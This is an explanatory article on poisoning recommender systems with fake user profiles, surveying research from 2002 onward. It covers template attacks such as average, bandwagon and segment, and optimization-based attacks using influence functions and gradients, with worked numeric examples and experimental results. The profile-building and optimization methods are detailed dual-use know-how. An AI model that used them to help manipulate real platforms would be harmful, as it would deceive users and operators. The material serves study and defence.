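# Poisoning recommender systems and online learning through fake users

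## How recommenders learn from users and what a fake user can change

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will like and shows the highest-scoring ones. Shops use these systems to pick products, streaming services to pick films and songs, and social networks to pick posts. Most rely at least partly on collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on patterns in many users' ratings, clicks or purchases rather than on the items' content. For example, if people who share a user's taste in crime novels also liked a certain cookbook, the system recommends it to that user.

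Users supply a recommender's training data, so anyone who can open accounts can add to it. A fake user is an account that someone runs to influence the system rather than to use it, and its ratings or clicks make up a fake profile. Researchers use the terms "shilling" and "profile injection" for adding fake profiles to the training data, and newer papers mostly class it as data poisoning.

### The user-item matrix

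Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, describe the data as a list of triples, each containing a user, an item and a rating. The list can be written as a user-item matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of the cells are empty. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group, which filled just under 4% of the cells. The recommender predicts a rating by estimating the value of an empty cell. To make recommendations, it ranks the items a user hasn't rated, sometimes taking other criteria into account, and shows the top of the list.

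A fake user adds a row to the user-item matrix. The attacker controls every entry in that row but can't change other users' rows, so every column, including the target item's, still contains the real users' entries.

Some ratings are explicit, such as one to five stars. Others are implicit, meaning the operator infers a preference from a click, a purchase or the time a visitor spends on a page. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, point out that implicit ratings do not show dislike. A visitor who spends longer on page B than on page A probably likes B more, but need not dislike A. They add that an attacker cannot enter implicit ratings directly and has to send a program through the site to behave like a visitor, which they consider well within an attacker's means. Demoting an item through clicks alone is therefore awkward, because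 the attacker has to promote its rivals instead.

### From the matrix to a prediction

The oldest automated method looks for neighbours, meaning users whose past ratings resemble those of the person in question. In the version Lam and Riedl tested, the predicted rating of user $u$ for item $i$ is

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is $u$'s average rating across all the items $u$ has rated, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item, and $\bar r_v$ is $v$'s average rating. The weight $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity of the two users, measured as the correlation (at most 1) between their ratings of the items both have rated. The sums run over the $k$ most similar users who have rated item $i$ (Lam and Riedl used $k = 20$). The prediction is therefore $u$'s average rating plus a similarity-weighted average of how far each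 neighbour's rating of the item is above or below that neighbour's average.

Burke and colleagues give a small example on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice has not read Book 6, and an attacker who wants to sell it to her has added five fake profiles. These are the rows that matter:

| Account | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Book 6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | ? | |
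| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 0.97 |

Without the fake users, Alice's three nearest neighbours are Users 3, 4 and 2. All three rated Book 6 below their own averages, and the formula gives 0.29. Adding the fake users changes the nearest three to Fake 1, Fake 4 and User 3, and the formula then gives 0.68. The fake users became neighbours by copying the ratings of Alice and User 3, which a real attacker could rarely do exactly.

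Matrix factorization works differently. Training gives each user $u$ a short vector $x_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $y_i$ of the same length, and the prediction is

$$p_{u,i} = \mu + b_u + b_i + x_u \cdot y_i$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user's tendency to rate high or low, $b_i$ is the item's tendency to receive high or low ratings, and the last term is the inner product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up). With $\mu = 3.6$, $b_u = 0.1$, $b_i = -0.4$, $x_u = (1.2, 0.3)$ and $y_i = (0.8, -0.5)$, the inner product is 0.81 and the prediction 4.11. Training searches for the numbers that bring the predictions closest to the known ratings, usually with a penalty on large values.

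A fake user can affect Alice's predictions without resembling her, because its ratings change $b_i$ and $y_i$, which all users share. Ekstrand and colleagues give a simple estimate of $b_i$ that sums each rating's difference from $\mu + b_u$ and divides by the number of ratings plus a damping constant, for which they mention 25 as a useful value. Suppose real users rate a film 0.6 below the mean of 3.6, and 50 fake users give it five stars. With $\mu$ held fixed and every $b_u$ set to zero for simplicity, $b_i$ rises from −0.17 to 0.75 if the film had 10 real ratings, but only from −0.59 to −0.49 if it had 1,000.

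Lam and Riedl saw the same thing in their neighbour experiments, where the number of ratings a film already had strongly predicted how far an attack could lift it into recommendation lists. New items are easier to attack because they have few ratings, and they are also the items sellers most want to push. Lam and Riedl advised seeding new items with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers.

Many current systems replace the inner product with a neural network, and some now use a large language model to process a user's history or generate the recommendations. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among the deployed examples. It describes data poisoning as someone registering many accounts and submitting made-up ratings or reviews, an attack that was already familiar in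 2004.

### The retraining cycle

A recommender in service goes round a loop.

1. Users act. They rate, click, watch, buy or skip what the service puts in front of them. **The fake user enters here**, through the same buttons as everyone else and with no access to the servers.
2. The service logs each action as an event, with the account, the item and the time.
3. The operator filters the log, dropping duplicates, obvious bots and accounts that look staged. Whatever survives counts as somebody's preference.
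4. A training job fits the model to the remaining data. (A neighbour method has little to fit, but it has to recompute its similarities.)
5. The service ranks items with the new model and shows each user a list.
6. Real users respond to the lists, and their responses feed the next round.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formalises the fourth step. Training picks the parameters $\Theta$ that minimise a loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker can influence it only by adding malicious data $\mathcal{D}_M$ to $\mathcal{D}$. Some operators run the loop on a schedule, while others use online learning, updating the model as events arrive, so a fake click takes effect sooner.

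The sixth step can make an attack outlast the fake accounts behind it. Once a promoted item reaches real people, some will click on it, and deleting the fake profiles later does not delete those clicks. The attack may also change users' opinions. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues (2003) in which users shifted their own ratings toward whatever prediction the interface displayed, even a manipulated one. It was unclear whether the users' opinions had changed or only the ratings they gave, but the recommender receives the same number either way. However, people who try a bad item may also give it low ratings, which would push its score back down. An offline test that adds fake profiles to a public dataset, retrains once and inspects the lists stops at step five, so it cannot show whether real users' reactions would prolong the attack or counteract it.

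### What an attacker wants, knows and spends

Most of the literature deals with attacks that promote a target item ("push") or demote it ("nuke"). A third aim is to degrade the whole service until people stop trusting it. Wang and colleagues associate the first two aims with sellers and the third with rival platforms. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) makes the same distinction in computer security terms, calling an attack that ruins the service an attack on availability and one that leaves it running but changes particular results an attack on integrity. Integrity attacks are hard to notice from the usual dashboards. Across Lam and Riedl's 24 experiments, the average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 on a five-point scale.

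Attackers' real aims are often more complicated. A romance novelist gains little from appearing in a top-ten list if the nearest competitor is there as well. Burke and colleagues therefore suggest scoring an attack by how much it raises the attacker's expected utility, which is the sum over possible outcomes $k$ of the outcome's value to the attacker, $w_k$, times its probability, $P(k)$. An attacker may also want to reach only some users. In Lam and Riedl's example, recommending a heavy metal album to a classical music lover sells nothing and invites suspicion.

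Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, which affects how to interpret the successes they report. At one extreme, the attacker knows the algorithm, its parameters and all the ratings. The 2016 factorization paper makes this assumption, which it acknowledges seems extreme, so its results are best read as a worst case. In the middle, the attacker knows some statistics, such as each film's average rating, which MovieLens and the Internet Movie Database both showed publicly. At the other extreme is the black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the system's outputs and may train a surrogate model, an approximation of the real one, to test attacks on. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker knew little about the domain.

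An attacker's budget consists of accounts, actions per account, and time. Accounts take money or effort to create, and Lam and Riedl noted that requiring a CAPTCHA at sign-up adds to this. Actions are easy to automate, but too few give a fake user little influence and too many make it easy to detect. The neighbour method Lam and Riedl attacked reduces the similarity between two users who share fewer than 50 rated items, so a fake user with ten items in common with a real one keeps only a fifth of its weight. Their fake users avoided this reduction by rating every film in the catalogue, but they acknowledge that an operator could easily spot such accounts. Spreading a hundred five-star ratings over three months is less conspicuous than posting them in an hour, but the attacker waits longer for a result and has to maintain the accounts in the meantime.

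### Three measures

Attack size is the number of fake users as a percentage of the number of real users, so 50 fake accounts among 5,000 real ones make an attack size of 1%. This measure can make an attack look smaller than it is, because it ignores how many ratings each account submits. Lam and Riedl's largest attack used 100 fake users against 7,463 real ones, or 1.3%. But each fake user rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134, so there were about a third as many fake ratings as genuine ones.

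Prediction shift is the change in the target item's predicted rating, averaged over real users. The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of real users who have the target item among their top K recommendations. A made-up case with four users and K = 10 shows how far the two can diverge:

| User | Prediction before | Prediction after | Shift | Needed for the top 10 | In the top 10 after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
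| A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 | no |
| B | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | yes |
| C | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 4.5 | no |
| D | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.2 | yes |

The prediction shift is (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.4 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.9. HR@10 rises from 0 to 2/4, or 0.5. User C won't see the item even though C's prediction moved the most, by 1.4, while user D will see it after a shift of only 0.3.

Lam and Riedl found the same gap between prediction shift and hit ratio. Against an algorithm that compares items instead of users, one crude attack shifted predictions by only 0.07 points on average, yet target films appeared in users' top 40 more than three times as often as before. (They chose 40 because the median MovieLens search ended there.) Hit ratio is the relevant measure for a service that shows lists, but a large relative increase may still be a small absolute one. In that experiment, the average number of target films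 in a user's top 40 rose from 0.24 to about 0.8, out of 22 that the attackers were promoting at once.

### Origins

People worried about dishonest ratings before they studied shilling. Dellarocas proposed defences for the reputation systems of online marketplaces in 2000, when eBay was struggling with users who bought good feedback. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre began the study of attacks on collaborative filtering in 2002 with two papers, *Promoting Recommendations* and *Towards Robust Collaborative Filtering*, and published a longer analysis with Kushmerick in 2004. They showed that injected users could both raise and lower the predictions of the neighbour method, and developed a theory of how much noise such a method tolerates.

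In 2004, Lam and Riedl tested this on better-tuned algorithms and measured the effect on the lists people see as well as on the predictions. Their strongest attack on the user-based neighbour method used 100 fake users who rated other films near each film's average. It raised predictions for the target films by 1.30 points and increased the number of those films in the average user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5. These were offline tests on a copy of the data. Part of the motivation came from a long-standing MovieLens user who was convinced that people were shilling new releases on the live site. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this in the real ratings and found none.

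## Fake profiles built from templates against neighbourhood methods

Lam and Riedl's fake users gave the target films five stars and every other film a random rating near some average. Over the next few years, researchers described several more such rules for building fake profiles, usually called attack models or templates. An attacker can follow most of them while knowing very little about the ratings in the system.

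### The parts of a profile

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, splits the catalogue into four parts. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. The attacker picks the selected items deliberately, usually because certain real users like them. Filler items are chosen at random to make the profile resemble a real user's. The remaining items, in practice almost the whole catalogue, stay unrated. Williams used MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films. In this dataset, a fake user with fillers for 3% of the films rates about 50 and leaves more than 1,600 blank.

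The templates differ in how they fill these parts. Williams defines the first five below, and *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the sixth.

| Template | Selected items | Filler ratings | Target rating | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | random, around the mean of all ratings | highest or lowest | the overall mean and spread |
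| Average | none | random, around each item's own mean | highest or lowest | the mean of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | a few very popular items, highest rating | as in random | highest | which items are popular |
| Segment | a few items that one group likes, highest rating | lowest | highest | what that group likes |
| Love/hate | none | highest | lowest | nothing |
| Reverse bandwagon | a few widely disliked items, low ratings | as in random | lowest | which items people dislike |

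The random template is weak because its filler ratings are noise, which matches real users' ratings only by chance. The average template does better because most people's tastes partly follow the consensus. Nearly everyone rates the best-loved films above the worst ones, so a profile that follows each film's mean rating correlates a little with nearly everyone. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, report that using the means for a small subset of films works just as well against user-based methods as collecting them for every film.

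The bandwagon template overlaps with real users with less effort, by rating films that a large share of them have rated. Williams used the five most-rated films in the dataset, among them *Star Wars* and *Titanic*, which anyone could have guessed from box office lists. The reverse bandwagon template does the same with films that people agree are bad.

Love/hate looks too crude to work, yet Williams found it one of the most effective ways to demote an item under a user-based method. Part of the reason is that the user-based formula measures each rating against the neighbour's own average. A love/hate profile averages almost five, so its single star for the target counts as nearly −4, while the same star in a profile averaging 3.6 counts as −2.6. The profile still has to become somebody's neighbour, and that depends on details of the implementation, since a row of identical filler ratings has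 no variation for a correlation to measure. (Such a row is also easy for detection statistics to pick out.)

Adding more filler ratings to each fake profile can weaken an attack. Sundar and colleagues ran a random attack on MovieLens 100K with a target film that averaged 1.9 stars and appeared in nobody's top 40. Adding fake users got the film recommended to more people, but adding fillers to each fake user eventually reduced that number. Williams likewise got the best results with fillers for only 3% of the films in the average template and 6% in the random one. Williams used the plain correlation, without the discount for small overlaps that led Lam and Riedl to have their fake users rate everything.

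### One fake profile, worked through

A made-up service has five real users and six films. Films 1 to 3 are horror, films 4 and 5 are romances, and film 6 is a new horror film that an attacker wants Ana, one of the users, to see. The attacker knows each film's mean rating but nothing about Ana. The attacker adds one fake profile from the average template, rounding the means and leaving film 5 unrated.

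| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 | Film 6 (target) | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Carla | 5 | | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Emma | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | | 2 | 0.85 |
| Omar | 2 | 1 | | 5 | 4 | 3 | −0.89 |
| Mean of real ratings | 4.0 | 3.25 | 4.33 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | |
| Fake user | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | | 5 | 0.90 |

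Ana and the fake user have films 1 to 4 in common. Ana's average over those four is 3.5 and the fake user's is 3.25, so their correlation is

$$w = \frac{(1.5)(0.75) + (0.5)(-0.25) + (0.5)(0.75) + (-2.5)(-1.25)}{\sqrt{9}\,\sqrt{2.75}} = \frac{4.5}{4.97} = 0.90$$

Suppose the recommender uses the two nearest neighbours. Before the attack these are Ben and Carla, who each rated film 6 one point below their own average. Ana's average is 3, so the prediction is 2.0. Afterwards they are the fake user, whose five stars are 1.4 above its average of 3.6, and Ben:

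$$p = 3 + \frac{0.90 \times 1.4 - 0.89 \times 1}{0.90 + 0.89} = 3.2$$

A second copy of the profile would displace Ben too and take the prediction to 4.4. The attacker has never seen Ana's ratings, but the fake user is closer to Ana than any real user is because Ana's taste happens to match the majority's. The profile would not affect predictions for someone with Omar's taste, because their similarity to it would be negative.

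### Why item-based methods are harder to move

Item-based methods compare columns of the matrix instead of rows. Two items are similar if the same users rate both above their own averages, or both below. The prediction is a weighted average of the ratings that the user has already given to similar items:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, and the sums run over the items most similar to $i$ among those $u$ has rated, excluding any with negative similarity. In the example, the horror fans rated film 6 below their averages and mostly did the same with the romances, so film 6's column resembles those of films 4 and 5. Ana gave films 4 and 5 one star each, so the item-based prediction is 1.0. The fake profile lowers the similarity of films 6 and 4 from 0.80 to 0.31, but the prediction stays at 1.0.

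Two things protect the item-based method. First, an attacker writes a fake user's entire row but can only add entries to an item's column, which real users have mostly filled. Second, the formula averages Ana's own ratings, so the fake user's five stars never enter the prediction directly, and the result can't exceed the highest rating being averaged. This limit is consistent with Lam and Riedl's observation that their item-based recommender rarely predicted very high or very low ratings.

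Their 2004 experiments measured the difference. Lam and Riedl crossed the two methods with the random and average templates, pushing and nuking, and 25, 50 or 100 fake users. These are the results for 100 fake users, with the shift counted as positive when it went the attacker's way:

| Attack | Shift, user-based | Shift, item-based | Change in top-40 appearances, user-based | Change in top-40 appearances, item-based |
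|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, random | 0.83 | 0.07 | +1,649% | +229% |
| Push, average | 1.30 | 0.47 | +1,918% | +117% |
| Nuke, random | 0.76 | −0.09 | −32% | +333% |
| Nuke, average | 0.96 | 0.36 | −75% | −71% |

Adding 25 average-template users moved user-based predictions by 1.03 points, more than twice as far as 100 of them moved item-based predictions. Some item-based results are strange. The random nuke made the target films appear more often, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain. The average push also had less effect on the lists as they added fake users (+158% with 25 and +117% with 100). The item-based percentages are relative to a very low base.

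One reviewer suspected that the user-based method was vulnerable only because it used 20 neighbours, which a few fake users could displace. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours and found the method slightly easier to attack. They advised operators to prefer item-based methods.

### The segment template

Lam and Riedl had also predicted that attacks on a chosen group of users would work better than attacks on everyone. Mobasher and colleagues tried this on item-based methods a year later. They began with a "favourite item" attack, where fake users give top ratings to the target and to the items one particular person likes. This works but requires knowing that person's ratings. The segment template replaces the person with a group whose tastes are easy to guess. For example, a novelist promoting a children's fantasy book would have the fake users give top ratings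 to it and to the Harry Potter books.

Much of the segment profile's effect comes from its odd-looking one-star fillers, which lower its average rating. For each pair of items, the usual item-based similarity measure takes the deviations of a profile's two ratings from that profile's average and adds their product to the numerator. An average-template profile with a mean of 3.6 that rates the target 5 and a popular film 4.2 adds 1.4 × 0.6, or 0.84. A segment profile with four five-star ratings and 46 one-star fillers has a mean of 1.32, so it adds 3.68 × 3.68, about 13.5, for the target and any of the selected films. In the example above, two segment profiles (five stars for all the horror films, one star for the romances) raise Ana's item-based prediction from 1.0 to 4.0, while two copies of the average profile leave it at 1.0.

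Mobasher and colleagues tested the template on MovieLens 100K. Their main segment consisted of users who had given four or five stars to any three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*, and they confirmed the results with a segment built around Harrison Ford's films. Average and bandwagon profiles had barely affected the item-based lists, with hit ratios of no more than about 3% even in a top 50. Segment profiles at an attack size of 1%, about nine accounts, got the target into the lists of far more of the horror fans, but had a much smaller effect on users as a whole. The attack had a stronger effect on users who had liked more horror films, but liking two was enough for a strong effect.

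The segment template still left the two methods unequally vulnerable. Mobasher and colleagues (2007), in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, concluded from a larger set of simulations that both are highly vulnerable to specific templates, but that "item-based proved far more robust overall", a passage Linden (2007) quotes in *Attacking recommender systems*. They suggested that hybrids, which also compare the items' content, might be more robust than either.

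Attacks that target a group of users were designed for neighbourhood methods, but they can also work against matrix factorization. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) found that fake users can easily promote an item to one cluster of users in these systems.

### Attackers who have to collect the ratings

MovieLens 100K is small and unusually dense, with ratings for about 6% of its user-item pairs, and the experimenters had access to all of it. An outside attacker has to collect ratings page by page. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues simulated this on seven public datasets in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, an extension of their 2020 conference paper. Their crawler starts at the page of the target item or user and follows links between items and the people who rated them. Real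 sites limit heavy crawling with CAPTCHAs and blocked addresses, so the simulated attacker could visit only a small fraction of the pages.

Aiolli and colleagues computed users' nearest neighbours from only the ratings the crawler had collected and compared them with the neighbours in the full data. In the best cases, the overlap reached 65% on a mid-size dataset and 90% on a small one, but each figure is an average over only five users or items.

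They then attacked a neighbourhood recommender with random, average and bandwagon profiles built from the crawled ratings, and with copies of real profiles that had the target added. The attack size was 5%, and each fake user rated 5% of the catalogue. On the three datasets they report in detail, the attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, as in the older experiments, but usually did not put the target in the top ten. Nearly every attack worked on FilmTrust, which has only 1,507 users. On the larger datasets, every attack that used crawled data failed, even though 5% of the Netflix dataset's 480,000 users would mean about 24,000 fake accounts.

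Aiolli and colleagues conclude that crawled data are not enough for a successful attack in practice. Their experiments support this for the templates they tried, but missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. On BookCrossing, a sparse dataset with nine times as many books as users, the attacks failed even when the attacker had the full matrix. Most of the templates also need only averages and popular titles, so they do not use the neighbourhoods that the crawler reconstructed. The study did not test the segment template or profiles found by optimization, which might make better use of the same data.

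### Real fraudulent reviews

Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, studied existing fraud in Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants and Amazon reviews of beauty and health products. They trained a recommender with and without the suspected spammers' reviews and compared its predictions for all other users. The predictions shifted by 0.047 to 0.15 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 in earlier simulations. They argue that this shift is too small to promote or demote a product.

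The comparison with the templates is loose. Shrestha and colleagues used matrix factorization, not a neighbourhood method, and had to infer who the spammers were. On Yelp they relied on the site's own filter, and on Amazon they counted as a spammer anyone who had written a favourable review that readers mostly voted unhelpful. Accounts in all four datasets average fewer than two ratings each, so a typical spammer probably had almost no filler items. The spammers were perhaps trying to persuade readers and not thinking about the recommender. The study therefore gives a good idea of how ordinary review fraud affects recommendations as a side effect, but little evidence of what a deliberate attack could do.

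Small average shifts also hid larger effects on some users. In the Yelp restaurant data, where about a fifth of the accounts were suspect, 26.6% of the genuine users got worse recommendations because of the spam. In the other three datasets the share was between 0.7% and 5.6%. Users whose ratings least resembled the spammers' suffered most. Clumsy spammers, who rated against the consensus, mainly harmed users who followed it, while spammers who blended in with the majority harmed people with unusual tastes.

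## Computing fake profiles by optimization

Template attacks build fake profiles the same way for every recommender. An attacker who knows or can guess how a recommender trains can instead compute the profiles, by searching for the ratings or clicks that push training toward the result the attacker wants. Researchers have studied these attacks mainly since 2016, first against matrix factorization and later against graph-based and neural recommenders. The evidence below comes from offline tests on public datasets.

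### One optimization inside another

Write $X$ for the real users' data, $\hat X$ for the fake profiles and $\theta$ for everything the recommender learns, such as its user and item vectors. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\hat X}\; G(\theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[L(X,\theta) + L(\hat X,\theta)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the attacker's goal, for example the target item's hit ratio among real users, and $L$ is the recommender's training loss. The right-hand part represents the operator retraining the recommender. The attacker chooses $\hat X$ within limits on the number of fake users and the number of ratings per fake user.

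Other goals fit the same form. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* considers an attacker who wants to ruin the service and maximizes the total change in all predictions, and one who wants to sell something and maximizes the sum of the target's predicted ratings. It also combines the two objectives, with a negative weight on the total change when the attacker wants to promote the target while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

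Optimizing fake profiles is hard partly because the choices are discrete. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, consider fake users who either click on an item or don't, so the number of possible attacks is 2 to the power of the number of fake users times the number of items. Their toy experiment had 100 fake users and 300 items, which makes 2^30,000 possible attacks, and testing each one requires retraining the recommender. The hit ratio also changes in jumps, as the target item enters or leaves users' recommendation lists, so there is no gradient to follow.

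The usual remedy is to let the fake ratings take fractional values and to replace the hit ratio with a smooth substitute that is higher when the target scores close to or above the items in each user's list. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on the real and fake data, computes the gradient of this goal (how much a small change in each fake rating would change it), moves the ratings a small step in that direction and trains again. At the end, the attacker rounds the ratings to permitted values. Computing the gradient is the difficult part, because the fake ratings affect the goal only through a complete training run.

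### The gradient from the optimality conditions

The 2016 paper avoids differentiating the training run by using only its endpoint. At a minimum of the training loss, no small change to any vector reduces the loss, which gives an equation for each vector. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies the same idea to recommendation lists.

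Take a factorization without the averages and biases, so that the prediction is $x_u \cdot y_i$. Training minimizes the squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the squared lengths of all vectors. One fake user has the vector $z$ and gives the target item $t$ the rating $w$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's vector $y_t$ to zero gives

$$\lambda y_t = \sum_u (r_{u,t} - x_u\cdot y_t)\,x_u + (w - z\cdot y_t)\,z$$

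where the sum runs over the real users who rated the target. Collecting the terms that contain $y_t$ turns this into

$$A\,y_t = \sum_u r_{u,t}\,x_u + w\,z, \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_u x_u x_u^\top + z z^\top$$

Now treat the user vectors, including $z$, as constants. Then $A$ is constant too, and differentiating with respect to $w$ gives

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial w} = A^{-1} z, \qquad \frac{\partial p_{a,t}}{\partial w} = x_a^\top A^{-1} z$$

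for any real user $a$. The effect is large when the fake user's vector points the same way as the real user's. It is small when many people have rated the target, because each of them adds to $A$.

### A toy factorization

In a made-up recommender, each vector has a single entry, roughly a taste for horror. Ratings run from −2 to 2, with 0 as average, and $\lambda = 1$. Ana's entry is 1.5, Ben's is 1 and Omar's is −1. Ben gave the target film −1, Omar gave it 0, and Ana hasn't rated it. The film's entry is therefore −1/3, and Ana's predicted rating is 1.5 × (−1/3) = −0.5.

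The attacker adds a fake user who gives the target a 2 and a well-known horror film, whose entry is 1, a rating of 1. Suppose the real users and the horror film have so many other ratings that their entries hardly change. Retraining then has to find only the target's entry $y$ and the fake user's entry $z$, which must satisfy

$$y = \frac{-1 + 2z}{3 + z^2}, \qquad z = \frac{1 + 2y}{2 + y^2}$$

The solution is $y = 0$ and $z = 0.5$, so Ana's prediction rises to 0.

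In this example $A = 3.25$, so the formula gives an effect of 1.5 × 0.5 / 3.25 = 0.23 for raising the target's rating by one point. But the target already has the highest possible rating, so it can't be raised further. The formula gives an effect of zero for changing the horror film's rating, because that rating doesn't appear in the target's equation.

The true effect is far from zero, because a higher rating for the horror film raises $z$, which raises $y$, which raises $z$ a little more. If the horror film's rating changes by a small amount $dw_h$, the two equations give $dz = dw_h/2 + dy$ and $dy = (2/3.25)\,dz$. Substituting one into the other gives $dy = 0.8\,dw_h$, so Ana's prediction rises by 1.2 points per point of rating. The same calculation for the target's own rating gives 0.6 instead of 0.23.

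So the attacker raises the horror film's rating to 2. Retraining gives $z = 1.26$, $y = 0.33$ and a prediction of 0.50 for Ana. Extrapolating from the gradient had given 1.2, but gradients are accurate only for small changes, so the attacker has to keep retraining. A badly chosen filler can leave the attacker worse off than no attack. If the fake user had given the horror film a 0, Ana's prediction would have fallen to −0.94, because training would have placed the fake user among people who dislike horror and moved the target toward them.

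### Choosing which real users to aim at

Fang and colleagues' gradient also holds the user vectors constant. It assigns fillers an effect only as competitors of the target item in a user's recommendation list. The attack uses the optimization just to choose a fake user's fillers. It picks the 20 items with the highest computed ratings, discards those ratings, and draws new ones around each item's mean, as in the older average template.

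The influence function in their title has another job. It estimates how a trained model would change if one training example disappeared, without retraining. Removing user $k$'s rating of item $j$ changes the prediction for user $o$ and the target by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta p_{o,t}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_{k,j}$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings, $\ell_{k,j}$ is the loss on the removed rating and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Reading from the right, the factors are how hard the rating pulls on the parameters, how far the parameters give way, and how much the prediction responds. Fang and colleagues add up the size of these effects for each real user's ratings and optimize the attack for only the 400 users with the largest totals. They prove a guarantee for this selection, but it does not extend to the hit ratio.

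These are their 2020 results for random target items on a Yelp dataset with 11,534 users. The attacker knew the data, the model and its parameters. Without an attack, the average HR@10 was 0.0015.

| Attack size | 2016 gradient attack | Optimized for all real users | Optimized for 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| 0.5% | 0.162 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| 1% | 0.416 | 0.432 | 0.442 |
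| 5% | 0.644 | 0.681 | 0.681 |

With 58 fake users (0.5%), the target item appeared in the top ten recommendations for more than a fifth of real users. Most of the improvement over the 2016 attack came from optimizing for recommendation lists instead of all predictions. Selecting influential users added little, and at 0.5% it did slightly worse than using everyone.

### Differentiating through the training steps

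Tang and colleagues argued that the earlier attacks computed the gradient incorrectly because they ignored the trained parameters' dependence on the fake data. This criticism is a little too harsh on the optimality-condition method, which accounts for the response of the item vectors but leaves out that of the user vectors. In the toy example, a filler could help the target only through the user vectors' response.

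Their alternative is to differentiate the training itself. Each step of gradient descent computes $\theta_{l+1} = \theta_l - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_l, \hat X)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ now covers both real and fake data. Differentiating this with respect to the fake data gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{l+1}}{d\hat X} = (I - \eta H_l)\,\frac{d\theta_l}{d\hat X} - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat X}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_l, \hat X)$$

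The last term is the direct effect of the fake data on this step, and the term before it carries forward the data's effect on all earlier steps. Standard machine learning software can do the calculation by working backwards from the final step, but it has to store the parameters from every step. Stopping partway back reduces the computation and memory needed.

They tested this on synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. Going back through all 100 training steps produced an HR@10 of 0.568 for the target, and going back through only about five still produced 0.368. They also tested it on Gowalla, a real dataset of check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues, with an attack size of 1%. When the surrogate was weighted matrix factorization (WRMF), a version for clicks, going back through a tenth of the steps mostly worked much better than the older shortcut. With a neural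 surrogate it brought no general improvement, so their criticism holds for factorization but not for every surrogate.

The hit ratios on Gowalla were much lower than those on Yelp. When WRMF was also the victim, the share of users with at least one of five popular target venues in their top 50 rose from 0.101 to 0.141. The training loss probably explains part of the gap. The factorization in the Yelp experiment learns only from ratings that people gave, whereas WRMF counts every missing click as weak evidence that the user isn't interested. On Gowalla, 131 fake users therefore have to outweigh about 13,000 real ones, most of whom never clicked on the target.

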